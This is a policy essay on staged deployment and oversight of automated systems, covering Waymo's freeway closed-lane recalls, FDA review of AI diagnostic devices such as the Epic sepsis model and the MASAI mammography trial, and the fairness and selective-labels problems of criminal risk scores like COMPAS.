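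The evidence on deaths is still unsettled. At least two people had died in crashes involving a driverless Waymo by the end of 2025. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. In September a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo that had slowed for a pedestrian, and a second driver then hit him. The Waymo's driving doesn't seem to have been the main cause in either case. The hub's count of three serious crashes through June 2026 includes any fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it covers were fatal. The count leaves out crashes for which Waymo couldn't get a police report.

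Waymo has now driven almost exactly the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure assumed no deaths. If the two known deaths were the only ones through June 2026, the 95% range would be 0.1 to 2.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The American average of about 1.2, which includes rural roads and freeways, is well within that range. The large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since mostly the same kinds of crashes cause both, but the number of deaths alone isn't yet enough to prove it.

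### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo carried its own employees on freeways for more than a year before opening freeway rides to the public in November 2025. Problems emerged the following spring. The dates below come from a copy of the federal recall entry, *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), and from company filings as reported in The Washington Times (2026), The American Bazaar (2026) and Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

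| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| **11 April** | A Waymo drives past closure signs into a freeway work zone in Phoenix |
| **19 April** | Waymos do the same five more times; the company later restricts freeway driving in Phoenix |
| **18 May** | Seven Waymos drive into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area |
| **19 May** | Waymo suspends all freeway driving |
| **8 June** | Waymo decides to recall 3,871 cars |
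| **16 June** | It begins installing new software |
| **25 June** | It resumes freeway driving |
| **1 October to 6 November** | Eight more incidents in closed lanes |
| **9 November** | Three more |
| **11 November** | The California DMV bars Waymo from the state's freeways |
| **20 November** | Waymo announces two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars |

The spring fault arose because the software sometimes failed to recognise a work zone and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In November, a Waymo tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. The DMV called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", as Paoletto (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. Within about a week, Waymo had also stopped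 freeway trips in its other markets.

One of the November recalls concerned the closed lanes. Waymo had no software fix for that problem yet, so it kept its cars off freeways. The other recall concerned cars that didn't stay stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled them to. Waymo had fixed that fault before it filed the recall.

Defenders of staged deployment can cite much of this case in its favor. Waymo noticed the errors and reported them. It narrowed the service first in one city and then everywhere, and the DMV acted two days after the last cluster of incidents. Waymo said the autumn incidents involved no injuries or collisions. Passengers could still use the service on ordinary streets, where its record is excellent. A regulator that can withdraw permission for one kind of road, instead of the whole permit, is much more likely to use its power because doing so is less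 disruptive. This response compares well with the FAA's handling of the 737 MAX, which it allowed to keep flying after the first crash.

The absence of injuries is only weak evidence of safety. Even if the 11 autumn incidents were independent, the lack of a collision in any of them would rule out only a collision risk above about 24% per incident. The people at risk were road workers on foot, who had not consented to that risk.

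The incidents were probably not independent either. Seven cars made the same mistake on the same day in May because they ran the same software. A company therefore learns less from adding cars than one would expect from the extra mileage, and it exposes more people to the same fault. To learn how its software handles closures, Waymo needs data from many different closures rather than from many cars passing the same one.

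Waymo's return to freeways in the summer, nine days after it began to install the fix, is the hardest decision to defend. Federal law did not require anyone outside the company to judge the fix first, and the cars were entering closed lanes again in the autumn. The new software did not end the errors. It may have reduced them, but nobody can tell without published figures on how many closures the cars handled correctly. The Austin school district had likewise reported further violations around school buses after an update meant to prevent them.

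If Waymo had resumed freeway driving in June under a written rule to suspend it again after a single entry into a closed lane, it would have stopped in the autumn after the first incident instead of the eleventh. That rule would be too strict for a dented bumper, but it is reasonable for a repeat of the fault behind a recall, particularly when passengers can take a slower road.

There was also no entry test. Some dangers are so rare or strange that they emerge only in use, and the second movement of the Cruise car may have been one. But roadworks, school buses, officers directing traffic and flooded lanes are foreseeable, and a human learner has to know about most of them before driving. Flooded lanes led to another Waymo recall in May 2026, after cars on faster roads slowed for deep water but did not stop. Waymo tests on closed courses and may have tested for all of these hazards, but no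 federal rule required it to show anyone the results.

Such a test would be fairly cheap. By the 3/n rule, 300 varied closures without an error would show that the cars fail in fewer than about 1 in 100. A company could build some of the closures on a track with cones and signs, and simulate the rest from recordings of real roadworks. An examiner would choose the layouts and keep them secret so that the company couldn't tune the software to them. The test would keep software that fails often off roads where crews are working. Passing wouldn't prove that the cars are safe on freeways, though, and a failure rate of 1 in 100 is far too high for a large fleet.

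California could now try this. Its restriction will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*. The DMV could first require the company to pass a test of how its cars handle closures, then let it return with a few cars on a few freeways, and make it stop again the first time a problem recurs.

Waymo could object that delay leads to more deaths, as RAND's *The Enemy of Good* argues. The objection would be strong on city streets, where Waymo's cars have a long record and the DMV would be taking away something that very probably prevents injuries. Nobody has published a comparable record for freeways, so waiting a few months there mostly means longer journeys.

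## Medical diagnosis: harm that surfaces late

If a program misses a small breast tumour, the patient may not find the lump until two years later, and even then nobody may think to check the old scan. By contrast, somebody usually knows within hours when a Waymo drives into a closed lane. American law requires more proof before use for most diagnostic software than for robotaxis, but the amount varies widely, and some diagnostic software needs none.

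### Three routes to the market

| Route | Which devices use it | What the maker must show |
|---|---|---|
| **510(k) clearance** | Mostly moderate-risk devices that resemble one already on the market | The device has the same intended use as the older one and is at least as safe and effective |
| **De Novo** | New kinds of low- or moderate-risk device with no older equivalent | General rules, plus special ones for this kind of device, give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness |
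| **Premarket approval** | Class III devices | Valid scientific evidence, usually from clinical trials, that this device is safe and effective |

Most AI devices go through the FDA's 510(k) process. For a program that reads scans, the evidence is typically a test on stored images whose diagnoses are already known, sometimes with a study of how radiologists perform with and without the program. The FDA seldom asks for a trial in which the program affects real patients.

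De Novo review can require much more. In 2018 the FDA used it to authorise IDx-DR, which diagnoses diabetic eye disease without a doctor reading the images. The maker had run a trial with 900 patients at ten clinics. The program correctly identified 87% of those who had more than mild disease and 90% of those who did not. Once a De Novo device is on the market, rivals can seek 510(k) clearance by comparing their products with it.

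Clearing a device because it resembles an older one works well for a new scalpel but is less reassuring for a neural network, because two programs with the same purpose and similar average accuracy can fail on quite different patients. The older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one, so small differences can add up.

By July 2025 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, up from 950 in August 2024, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025). Most make predictions from data rather than generate text or images.

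### Tools that escape review

The FDA reviews software only if it counts as a medical device. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a device if it meets four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions.
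4. The professional can review the basis for each recommendation independently, and so need not rely mainly on the software.

The FDA loosened its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Previously, software that gave a doctor one recommendation instead of a list of options counted as a device. The agency now generally doesn't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Software that issues emergency alerts is still likely to count as a device, since the doctor has no time to check the reasoning.

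The X-ray triage program counts as a device because it reads images. A program that reads a patient's notes and blood tests and suggests a cancer diagnosis to a doctor may not count as one, although an error could be just as deadly. The two would rank much closer together in IMDRF's matrix, which grades software by how serious the patient's condition is and how the output is used.

The exemption relies on the doctor as a safeguard, which is reasonable if doctors actually check the tool's reasoning. The exemption also affects what companies build. Reason Foundation's *Comments to the Department of Health and Human Services* reports that developers remove useful features, such as urgent alerts and specific probabilities, to keep their products outside the device rules. Reason, a free-market think tank, concludes that the rules make tools weaker. One could equally conclude that the exemption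 is too attractive, because a company can avoid review by making its product less informative.

Scott Gottlieb, a former FDA commissioner now at the American Enterprise Institute, would exempt more software from the rules. In AEI's *New FDA Policies Could Limit the Full Value of AI in Medicine*, he argues that treating advanced tools in health records as devices could keep them out of those records, where they would be most useful. A group of experts writing in *JAMA* in October 2025 instead wanted to expand FDA oversight, according to Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025).

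### Approving updates in advance

The maker of a medical device normally has to file a new submission with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. This rule suits hip implants better than software that improves every few months. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA approve a range of future changes along with the device. The maker can then carry out those changes without filing again, as ArentFox Schiff's *Beyond the Algorithm* explains. The first plans date from 2020, and Congress wrote the option into law in 2022.

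The plan describes the changes, explains how the maker will test and release them, and assesses their risks. *Regulatory and Policy Landscape*, a handbook for academic hospitals, adds that the plan should specify how the maker will monitor for unintended effects.

Suppose the X-ray triage program detects 94% of collapsed lungs when the FDA clears it. Its plan lets the maker retrain it on more films and add two new models of scanner. The plan doesn't let the program read CT scans or file away normal films unread, because those would be new uses. Before each release, the maker must test the new version on 600 films of collapsed lungs from hospitals that supplied no training data. The lower end of the 95% confidence range for the detection rate must be at least 92%. (A real plan would also limit false alarms.)

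- The first update detects 570 of the 600, or 95%. The range starts at about 93%, so the maker can release it.
- The second detects 558, or 93%. The range starts at about 91%, so the maker can't release it, even though 93% is above the limit.
- The third adds a new scanner and detects 570 again. But only 60 of the films came from that scanner, and the program detected 57 of them. That is also 95%, but with so few films the range starts at about 86%. If the plan requires each scanner to pass separately, the maker has to collect more films.

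A maker can also pass by luck if it tries often enough. If it tests 20 versions that each truly detect 92%, using fresh films for each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass. A good plan therefore limits the number of attempts or keeps a final set of films that the maker has never seen.

A change control plan combines a certificate with stages. The FDA certifies the first version and the test that later versions must pass, and the product then advances one version at a time. But the maker decides whether a version has passed, so each update is closer to self-certification. The plan also doesn't have to limit how many hospitals get an update first. It would protect patients better if the maker sent each update to a few hospitals, compared their results with those of hospitals still using the old version, and went back to the old version if the new one did worse.

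These plans cover separate versions, each fixed until the next. As of November 2024, the FDA had not approved any device that keeps learning while in use, according to the Norwegian Directorate of Health.

### How much clinical testing came first

Three studies have counted how many AI devices reached the American market with clinical evidence. They used different definitions, so their figures are not directly comparable.

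| Study | Devices | Evidence before or around authorisation | After authorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2024** | 521 | 226 had no published clinical validation; 148 had prospective validation, including 22 with randomised trials | Not studied |
| **Lin and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025** | 691 | FDA summaries reported prospective studies for 53, randomised trials for 6 and patient outcomes for 3 | Makers recalled 40 devices, or 5.8% |
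| **Lee and colleagues, *JAMA Health Forum*, 2025** | 950 | The vast majority of recalled devices had not been through clinical trials | Makers recalled 60 devices, or 6.3%, in 182 recalls |

Lee and colleagues found that about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Diagnostic or measurement errors were the most common cause, accounting for 109 of the 182 recalls. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls.

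These results suggest that review often misses faults that show up soon afterwards. The 43% overstates the problem somewhat, though, because many of the devices were too new when the study ended to have had a late recall. The recalls don't prove that trials would have prevented them, since most devices that weren't recalled hadn't been through trials either. A recall can also mean that monitoring worked. Large companies may have more recalls partly because more hospitals use their products and report faults.

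The low number of reported injuries is more worrying than the number of recalls. Lin and colleagues found 489 adverse events across all 691 devices, including 30 injuries and one death. That seems too few for devices that read millions of scans, probably because hardly anyone reports a missed diagnosis as a device fault. The harm looks like the result of the patient's disease or a mistake by the doctor who signed the report. The American Hospital Association wants the FDA to change its reporting system to capture AI-specific problems, such as a mismatch between the training data and a hospital's patients, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

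According to Medical Device Network (2025), the FDA believes that tests on stored data can establish a baseline but are not designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change.

### A sepsis alert that spread before outside testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and quick treatment with antibiotics saves lives. Software from Epic, the largest American supplier of electronic health records, included a model that estimated a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model without FDA review and before any large independent test.

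In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such a test in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They compared the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. At the alert threshold they studied, the model

- flagged 18% of all stays
- missed 67% of the sepsis cases
- was right in only 12% of the stays it flagged.

Epic's documents had reported an "area under the curve" of 0.76 to 0.83, but Michigan measured 0.63. The area under the curve is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

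Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before they use it. If so, that strengthens the case for testing it locally. At Michigan's rate of roughly 240 sepsis cases a month, one month of shadow mode would have been enough to show that the model caught between 27% and 39% of them.

Epic released a revised version in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own data. A second Michigan study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2024, found that the older model looked accurate when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a blood culture, it gave higher scores to just 53% of the patients who developed sepsis. The model had mostly picked up signs that doctors already suspected an infection. UC San Diego's *Response to the White House Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* describes the same fault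 in a sepsis model that used an order for intravenous antibiotics as a predictor and performed poorly at several health systems. It adds that hospitals have no way to compare such basic facts about the dozens of sepsis models on sale.

The Epic model did speed up treatment at MetroHealth in Cleveland. In a randomised trial of about 600 emergency patients there, those whose doctors and pharmacists saw its alerts got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. The model may have helped more there than elsewhere because pharmacists acted on the alerts too. A tool's value can depend as much on the staff around it as on its accuracy, which is why Penn LDI, a health policy institute, calls local validation nonnegotiable.

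In 2024 the FDA authorised a different sepsis tool, Sepsis ImmunoScore, through De Novo. By then hospitals had been using unreviewed models for years.

### The MASAI mammography trial

Sweden introduced AI into breast screening in almost the opposite way. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, a program called Transpara first scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist then read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

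The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. Some of these grow quickly between screenings, but others were visible on the earlier mammogram. *The Lancet* published the final results in January 2026.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Women analysed** | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| **Readings by radiologists** | 61,248 | 109,692 |
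| **Cancers found at screening** | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| **False alarms** | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| **Interval cancers** | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

The researchers aimed to rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers, and they did. The rate with AI was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial does not prove that AI reduces interval cancers. Screening with AI did find a larger share of the cancers (81% against 74%) with 44% fewer readings.

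Interval cancers help show whether finding more tumours at screening benefits women. Some small tumours would never have harmed the woman, and treating them harms her for no benefit. If the extra tumours found with AI were all harmless, we would not expect fewer dangerous ones later. The AI group had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, which is encouraging, although the numbers are small. It will take longer to establish how many of the extra tumours were harmless.

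This proof took nearly five years from the first patient to the final result. In 2023, a first safety analysis of 80,000 women already showed at least as many cancers detected in the AI group as in the group screened the old way. If the final detection rates hold elsewhere, a country that waited found about 140 fewer cancers at screening for every 100,000 women it screened the old way than it would have found with AI. A country could reasonably have begun a staged rollout in 2023, with regions joining in random order, and kept counting interval cancers.

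Any deployment based on the MASAI trial would have had to keep the trial's safeguards. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial provides little evidence about AI programs that clear mammograms on their own. It also took place in one Swedish region, with a single AI program and mostly experienced radiologists.

### The FDA's questions about generative AI

Generative AI is harder to test than a program that scores mammograms, because a patient can ask it almost anything. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions about how to regulate these devices. According to the agency's page on the paper, it is neither draft nor final guidance, and it doesn't address whether the FDA has the legal power to do what the paper discusses.

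The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices rates each function of a device on two axes. One is how independently the function acts, in four steps from giving information, to directing somebody to act, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. The other is how serious the consequences would be if somebody relied on a wrong output. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives some of the paper's examples.

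| | Milder consequences | Graver consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Advises** | Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advising whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| **Acts alone** | Prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Ordering clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

A disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" does not move a function to a lower step. Advice to patients may belong on a higher step than the same advice to doctors, because patients can't check it. Sending everyone to hospital also counts as a harm.

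For the evidence before sale, the FDA is considering a "competency-based approach" modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first take standard tests of ten abilities, including whether it recognises emergencies, stays within its permitted role and admits uncertainty. The maker would then confirm the results in one or more of five ways, from the least risky to the most rigorous:

1. running the device on old patient records
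2. shadow mode
3. conversations with actors who play patients
4. having clinicians judge its answers in real cases
5. a prospective study, which might be a randomised trial.

The FDA would test the finished product, not just the language model inside it. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency thinks the range of possible inputs may be too large to test a representative sample.

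An exam is a sensible answer to that problem, but a good score is weaker evidence of competence in a language model than in a doctor. A person who can calculate a difficult dose can almost certainly notice that a patient has stopped breathing. A language model's abilities aren't linked in this way, so a high average score could hide a dangerous gap. Public test questions may also have been in the model's training data.

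After sale, the maker might have to repeat the tests at intervals, have independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watch for declining performance. The FDA asks whether such monitoring could justify accepting "greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks. It also asks how a maker should handle updates to a language model that another company owns.

This trade resembles the accelerated approval of drugs, where companies often finished the promised studies late. It would also be something of a departure for the FDA. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that earlier FDA guidance already allowed later data to fill gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to use that option. Lenz thinks the monitoring duties may need new legal powers. Without them, the FDA could accept weaker evidence in return for promises it can't enforce.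 Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA's paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or which generative tools count as devices.

### Who should carry the burden?

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with widely varying advice. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version and one group of patients, and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The first point is right, as the Epic model showed. But monitoring catches only the failures that become visible, and Innolitics would not suffer the harm from the rest.

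The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) accepts the two axes as a guide to how much evidence a device needs, but not as a new legal classification. The Chamber worries that small differences in a device's description could greatly change its maker's duties. It would also drop the word "competency", which suggests human-like ability, and test specific tasks instead. These points are fair. The Chamber also asks the FDA not to presume that patient-facing tools are riskier, but its case is weaker for tools that patients use at home, where no professional sees a wrong answer.

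Device makers have also resisted strict monitoring. MedTech Dive reported that the trade group AdvaMed, in comments on an earlier FDA request, called for reliance on existing quality rules and warned against "duplicative or prescriptive" new ones. Different groups made these arguments at different times, but if the FDA accepted both, devices would go on sale with less proof, and their makers would have no firm duty to look for harm to patients afterwards.

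Doctors and hospitals mostly don't want to be the last safeguard. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative devices, because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest association of American doctors, wants oversight proportional to risk. The American Hospital Association likewise favors closer monitoring of higher-risk devices and lighter duties for the rest.

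The providers are right about the software, but the maker can't do all the monitoring. Finding a delayed error requires both the hospital's knowledge of which patients came back with cancer and the maker's knowledge of which version of the program read their scans. OR Manager (2025) reports that small hospitals may also lack the staff to check AI tools on their own patients. The FDA could make the maker pay for the monitoring and require hospitals to supply the patient outcomes.

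The National Health Council, an American umbrella group for patient organisations, asked in earlier comments for rules that put patient safety, consistent performance and public trust first. Its members also include drug and device companies, so it does not speak only for patients. Patients commented on the August paper too, and they have the most to lose from a trade in which the missing evidence comes from them. Those who use a device early should at least know that the evidence for it is incomplete, as patients in Utah's pilot do.

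### Gottlieb's plan for academic hospitals

Academic medical centers increasingly build their own AI systems. In *JAMA Health Forum*, Gottlieb argues that Congress should create separate rules for models that these centers develop and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that Gottlieb thinks these models should be neither regulated as commercial devices nor left unregulated, and that three experts RAPS interviewed supported the plan.

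Staged deployment suits models that hospitals build for their own use. A hospital can test its model on its own records, run it in shadow mode, track its patients' outcomes and switch the model off the same day if a problem appears. It also has no sales to protect, although its researchers may be attached to their invention. A full FDA submission for a model that only one hospital will use might well cost more than it is worth.

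The plan would be dangerous if the "academic" label exempted a model permanently. A model should lose the exemption as soon as another institution uses it, because it may fail on that institution's patients. The rules would also need to establish governance and give someone outside the development team the power to stop the model.

### Which diagnostic uses can monitoring protect?

How soon a missed diagnosis surfaces depends on the disease and on who else looks at the patient.

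| Use | When a miss usually surfaces | Can monitoring protect patients? |
|---|---|---|
| **X-ray triage, with a radiologist reading every film that day** | Within hours | Yes |
| **Sepsis alert** | Within hours or days | Yes, after a trial in shadow mode |
| **Mammogram read by AI and one radiologist** | Up to two years later, or longer | Partly, with a comparison group and a cancer registry |
| **Mammogram that AI clears alone** | Up to two years later, or longer | Not without strong proof first |
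| **Chatbot that tells patients whether to seek care** | Anywhere from hours to years later, often at another hospital | Only if somebody contacts the patients or links their records |

Waiting for harm to appear is a poor way to detect it in breast screening. A clinic that screens 10,000 women a year would expect about 18 interval cancers from each year's group at the rate in MASAI's control group. A program that raised the rate by 20% would add three or four, which is less than the ordinary variation from year to year. By the time the clinic had counted one group's interval cancers, it would have screened another 20,000 women.

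A clinic can avoid part of the wait by having radiologists read the same mammograms as the program. To learn whether the program is worse than radiologists, the clinic needs to find only the cancers that the program misses and radiologists catch, and the radiologists' readings reveal these immediately. Suppose a region screens 50,000 women a year and its radiologists find 250 cancers. Suppose also that a program would clear 60% of the mammograms without a radiologist and miss 5% of the 250 cancers, or about 12 a year. If the region ran the program in shadow mode, with radiologists still reading every mammogram, it would discover about one miss a month, and none of these misses would harm a patient.

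If the region instead let the program clear mammograms and had radiologists re-read a random 10% of them, the radiologists would find about one missed cancer a year on average, with a 29% chance of finding none in a given year. The other 11 or so women whose cancers the program missed would be told their results were clear. Sampling is useful for checking a program that has already passed a stricter test, but it is a poor substitute for that test.

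Shadow mode can't show whether the extra tumours a program finds would ever have done harm, or whether radiologists grow careless once they rely on the program. Answering those questions requires a randomised trial with years of follow-up. A health service can start using the program during that trial if a radiologist still reads every film, as in Sweden.

The FDA's two axes do not capture how long an error can stay hidden. A program that advises a radiologist about a collapsed lung and one that advises about a small tumour could fall in the same place on the grid, since both give advice and could contribute to a death. Before the agency accepts more uncertainty in return for monitoring, it should also ask the maker how long a wrong answer would stay hidden and who would find it.

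## Criminal risk assessment: harm that the decision hides

If a judge jails a defendant who would have come back to court and committed no crimes if released, nothing that happens afterwards shows that the judge was wrong. A missed tumour, by contrast, eventually grows, so a health service that keeps good records can discover the error.

### How American courts came to use risk scores

American courts use risk scores in bail and sentencing decisions. A sentencing score estimates how likely a convicted person is to reoffend, usually over a few years. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a widely used pretrial tool, adds up points for nine facts about the defendant's age, charge and record. COMPAS, a commercial product, starts from a 137-item questionnaire, and its maker keeps the weighting secret.

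Courts, counties and state legislatures adopted these tools one jurisdiction at a time. No national body examined them first, and a state that did its own evaluation could take years to complete it. New York began testing COMPAS on people on probation in 2001, extended it to nearly all its probation departments by 2010, and published a full statistical evaluation in 2012.

The best-known legal challenge came from Wisconsin, where prosecutors charged Eric Loomis in 2013 in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high-risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score whose workings were a trade secret.

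In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that any sentencing report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings. One warning was that nobody had yet completed a study validating COMPAS on people in Wisconsin. The court therefore allowed judges to use COMPAS before that validation was done.

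A warning is also a weak safeguard if nobody can tell whether the judge heeded it. The sentencing judge said afterwards that Loomis would have received the same sentence without COMPAS, which may well be true but can't be checked.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as medium- or high-risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 48% of white defendants as low-risk, compared with 28% of Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

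Northpointe, the tool's maker, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend, and on that measure the two groups looked similar. About 63% of Black defendants with higher scores reoffended, compared with about 59% of white defendants with higher scores.

Both sides had their figures right. About 51% of the Black defendants in the data reoffended, compared with 39% of the white ones, and when such base rates differ, an imperfect score can't be fair in both senses. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a version of this in 2016, and Alexandra Chouldechova proved another. Let

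- p be the share of a group who reoffend
- v be the share of flagged people who reoffend
- m be the share of reoffenders whom the score misses
- f be the share of non-reoffenders whom the score flags.

In a group of one unit, the score correctly flags p(1 − m) people. For each of them it wrongly flags (1 − v)/v others, and the group has 1 − p people whom it could wrongly flag. So

f = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − v)/v] × (1 − m).

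If two groups reoffend at different rates, but a risk score's flags are correct equally often for both and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each, then it must wrongly flag a larger share of non-reoffenders in one group than in the other. The only exceptions are a score whose flags are never wrong and one that catches no reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 1,000 | 1,000 |
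| **Reoffend** | 500 | 200 |
| **Flagged** | 500 | 200 |
| **Flagged and reoffend** | 300 | 120 |
| **Flagged people who reoffend (v)** | 60% | 60% |
| **Reoffenders missed (m)** | 40% | 40% |
| **Non-reoffenders flagged (f)** | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but people who don't reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged in group A. The maker could reduce group A's false alarm rate to 10% by flagging only 125 people in that group, 75 of whom reoffend. Flags would still be right 60% of the time, but the score would miss 85% of group A's reoffenders and 40% of group B's.

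The theorem applies to judges as much as to software, so it does not justify going back to unaided judgment. It matters for the order of governance and deployment because someone has to choose a measure of fairness before anyone can test a tool against it, and monitoring cannot replace that choice. Idaho's 2019 bill, as introduced, required both equal prediction and balanced error rates. If "equal prediction" meant that a flag should be equally reliable for each group, hardly any real tool could have met both requirements.

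The base rates are also doubtful, since they measure arrests rather than crimes. If the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents will appear to reoffend more often than people elsewhere who behave the same way.

### What the record leaves out

Suppose a court handles 1,000 defendants. A risk score flags 300 of them, and the judge detains all 300. The police arrest 105 of the 700 released defendants, a rearrest rate of 15%. The record doesn't show how many of the 300 detained defendants would have offended if released.

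| Of the 300, would have offended | Needless detentions | What the score is worth |
|---|---|---|
| **45 (15%)** | 255 | Nothing, since the people it flags are no riskier than the rest |
| **120 (40%)** | 180 | Something, though most of the people in jail didn't need to be there |
| **210 (70%)** | 90 | A good deal |

The court's records would be identical in all three cases. Computer scientists call this the problem of selective labels, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe. After 100,000 defendants, the court would have a much more precise estimate of the 15%, but still no evidence of what the people in jail would have done if released.

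Shadow mode, in which judges decide without seeing the score, helps only a little. Researchers can check whether released defendants with high scores reoffend more than those with low scores. But the judge probably had a reason to release a high scorer, such as a steady job or a relative who came to the hearing. The high scorers in jail may therefore be more dangerous than those released, and the records don't show by how much. A certification test that uses old court files has the same limitation.

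Monitoring is misleading here because it records people who were released too readily but not people who were detained unnecessarily. If the court detained 600 people instead of 300, it would probably see fewer rearrests, and its results would seem to improve. A stopping rule that counts rearrests would therefore push the court towards jailing more people, whether or not they were dangerous. In terms of the earlier hospital model, a stage that relied on this monitoring would pass nearly any tool that detained too many people.

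These unseen errors do lasting damage. Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) compared defendants in Philadelphia and Miami who happened to get stricter bail judges with those who got more lenient ones. For defendants whose release depended on the judge, release lowered the chance of conviction by about 14 percentage points, mainly because fewer of them pleaded guilty. Release also made them more likely to have a formal job several years later.

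### Ways to recover the missing outcomes

Researchers can use the same differences between judges to set limits on how many detainees would have been rearrested. Suppose a second judge in the example gets similar defendants at random, releases 900 out of 1,000, and 171 of them are rearrested. If this judge releases everyone whom the first would release, plus 200 more, those 200 account for the 66 extra rearrests, a rate of 33%. So between 66 and 166 of the first judge's 300 detainees would have been rearrested. The range is wide because neither judge releases the remaining 100, so nobody knows how many of them would have been rearrested.

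Kleinberg and four colleagues (2018) used this approach on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 42% without more crime. Their measure of crime included missing court. Both estimates come from simulations that make the large assumption that judges would follow the algorithm.

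The method puts no one at additional risk, but it depends on an injustice, since some people go to jail only because of which judge they were assigned. It also stops working if the tool succeeds in making judges consistent. A court that wants to check a score this way has to do so before all its judges start following it.

Court rulings occasionally reveal the missing outcomes by accident. In 1966 the US Supreme Court decided in *Baxstrom v. Herold* that New York had unlawfully kept a man in a secure hospital for the criminally insane after his prison sentence ended. The state then moved about 970 patients, whom its psychiatrists had considered dangerous, to ordinary hospitals. Four years later, fewer than 3% were in a secure hospital or prison. Many were middle-aged and still in ordinary hospitals, so not all were free to offend, but the psychiatrists had clearly overestimated the danger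 and could have continued to do so indefinitely without the ruling.

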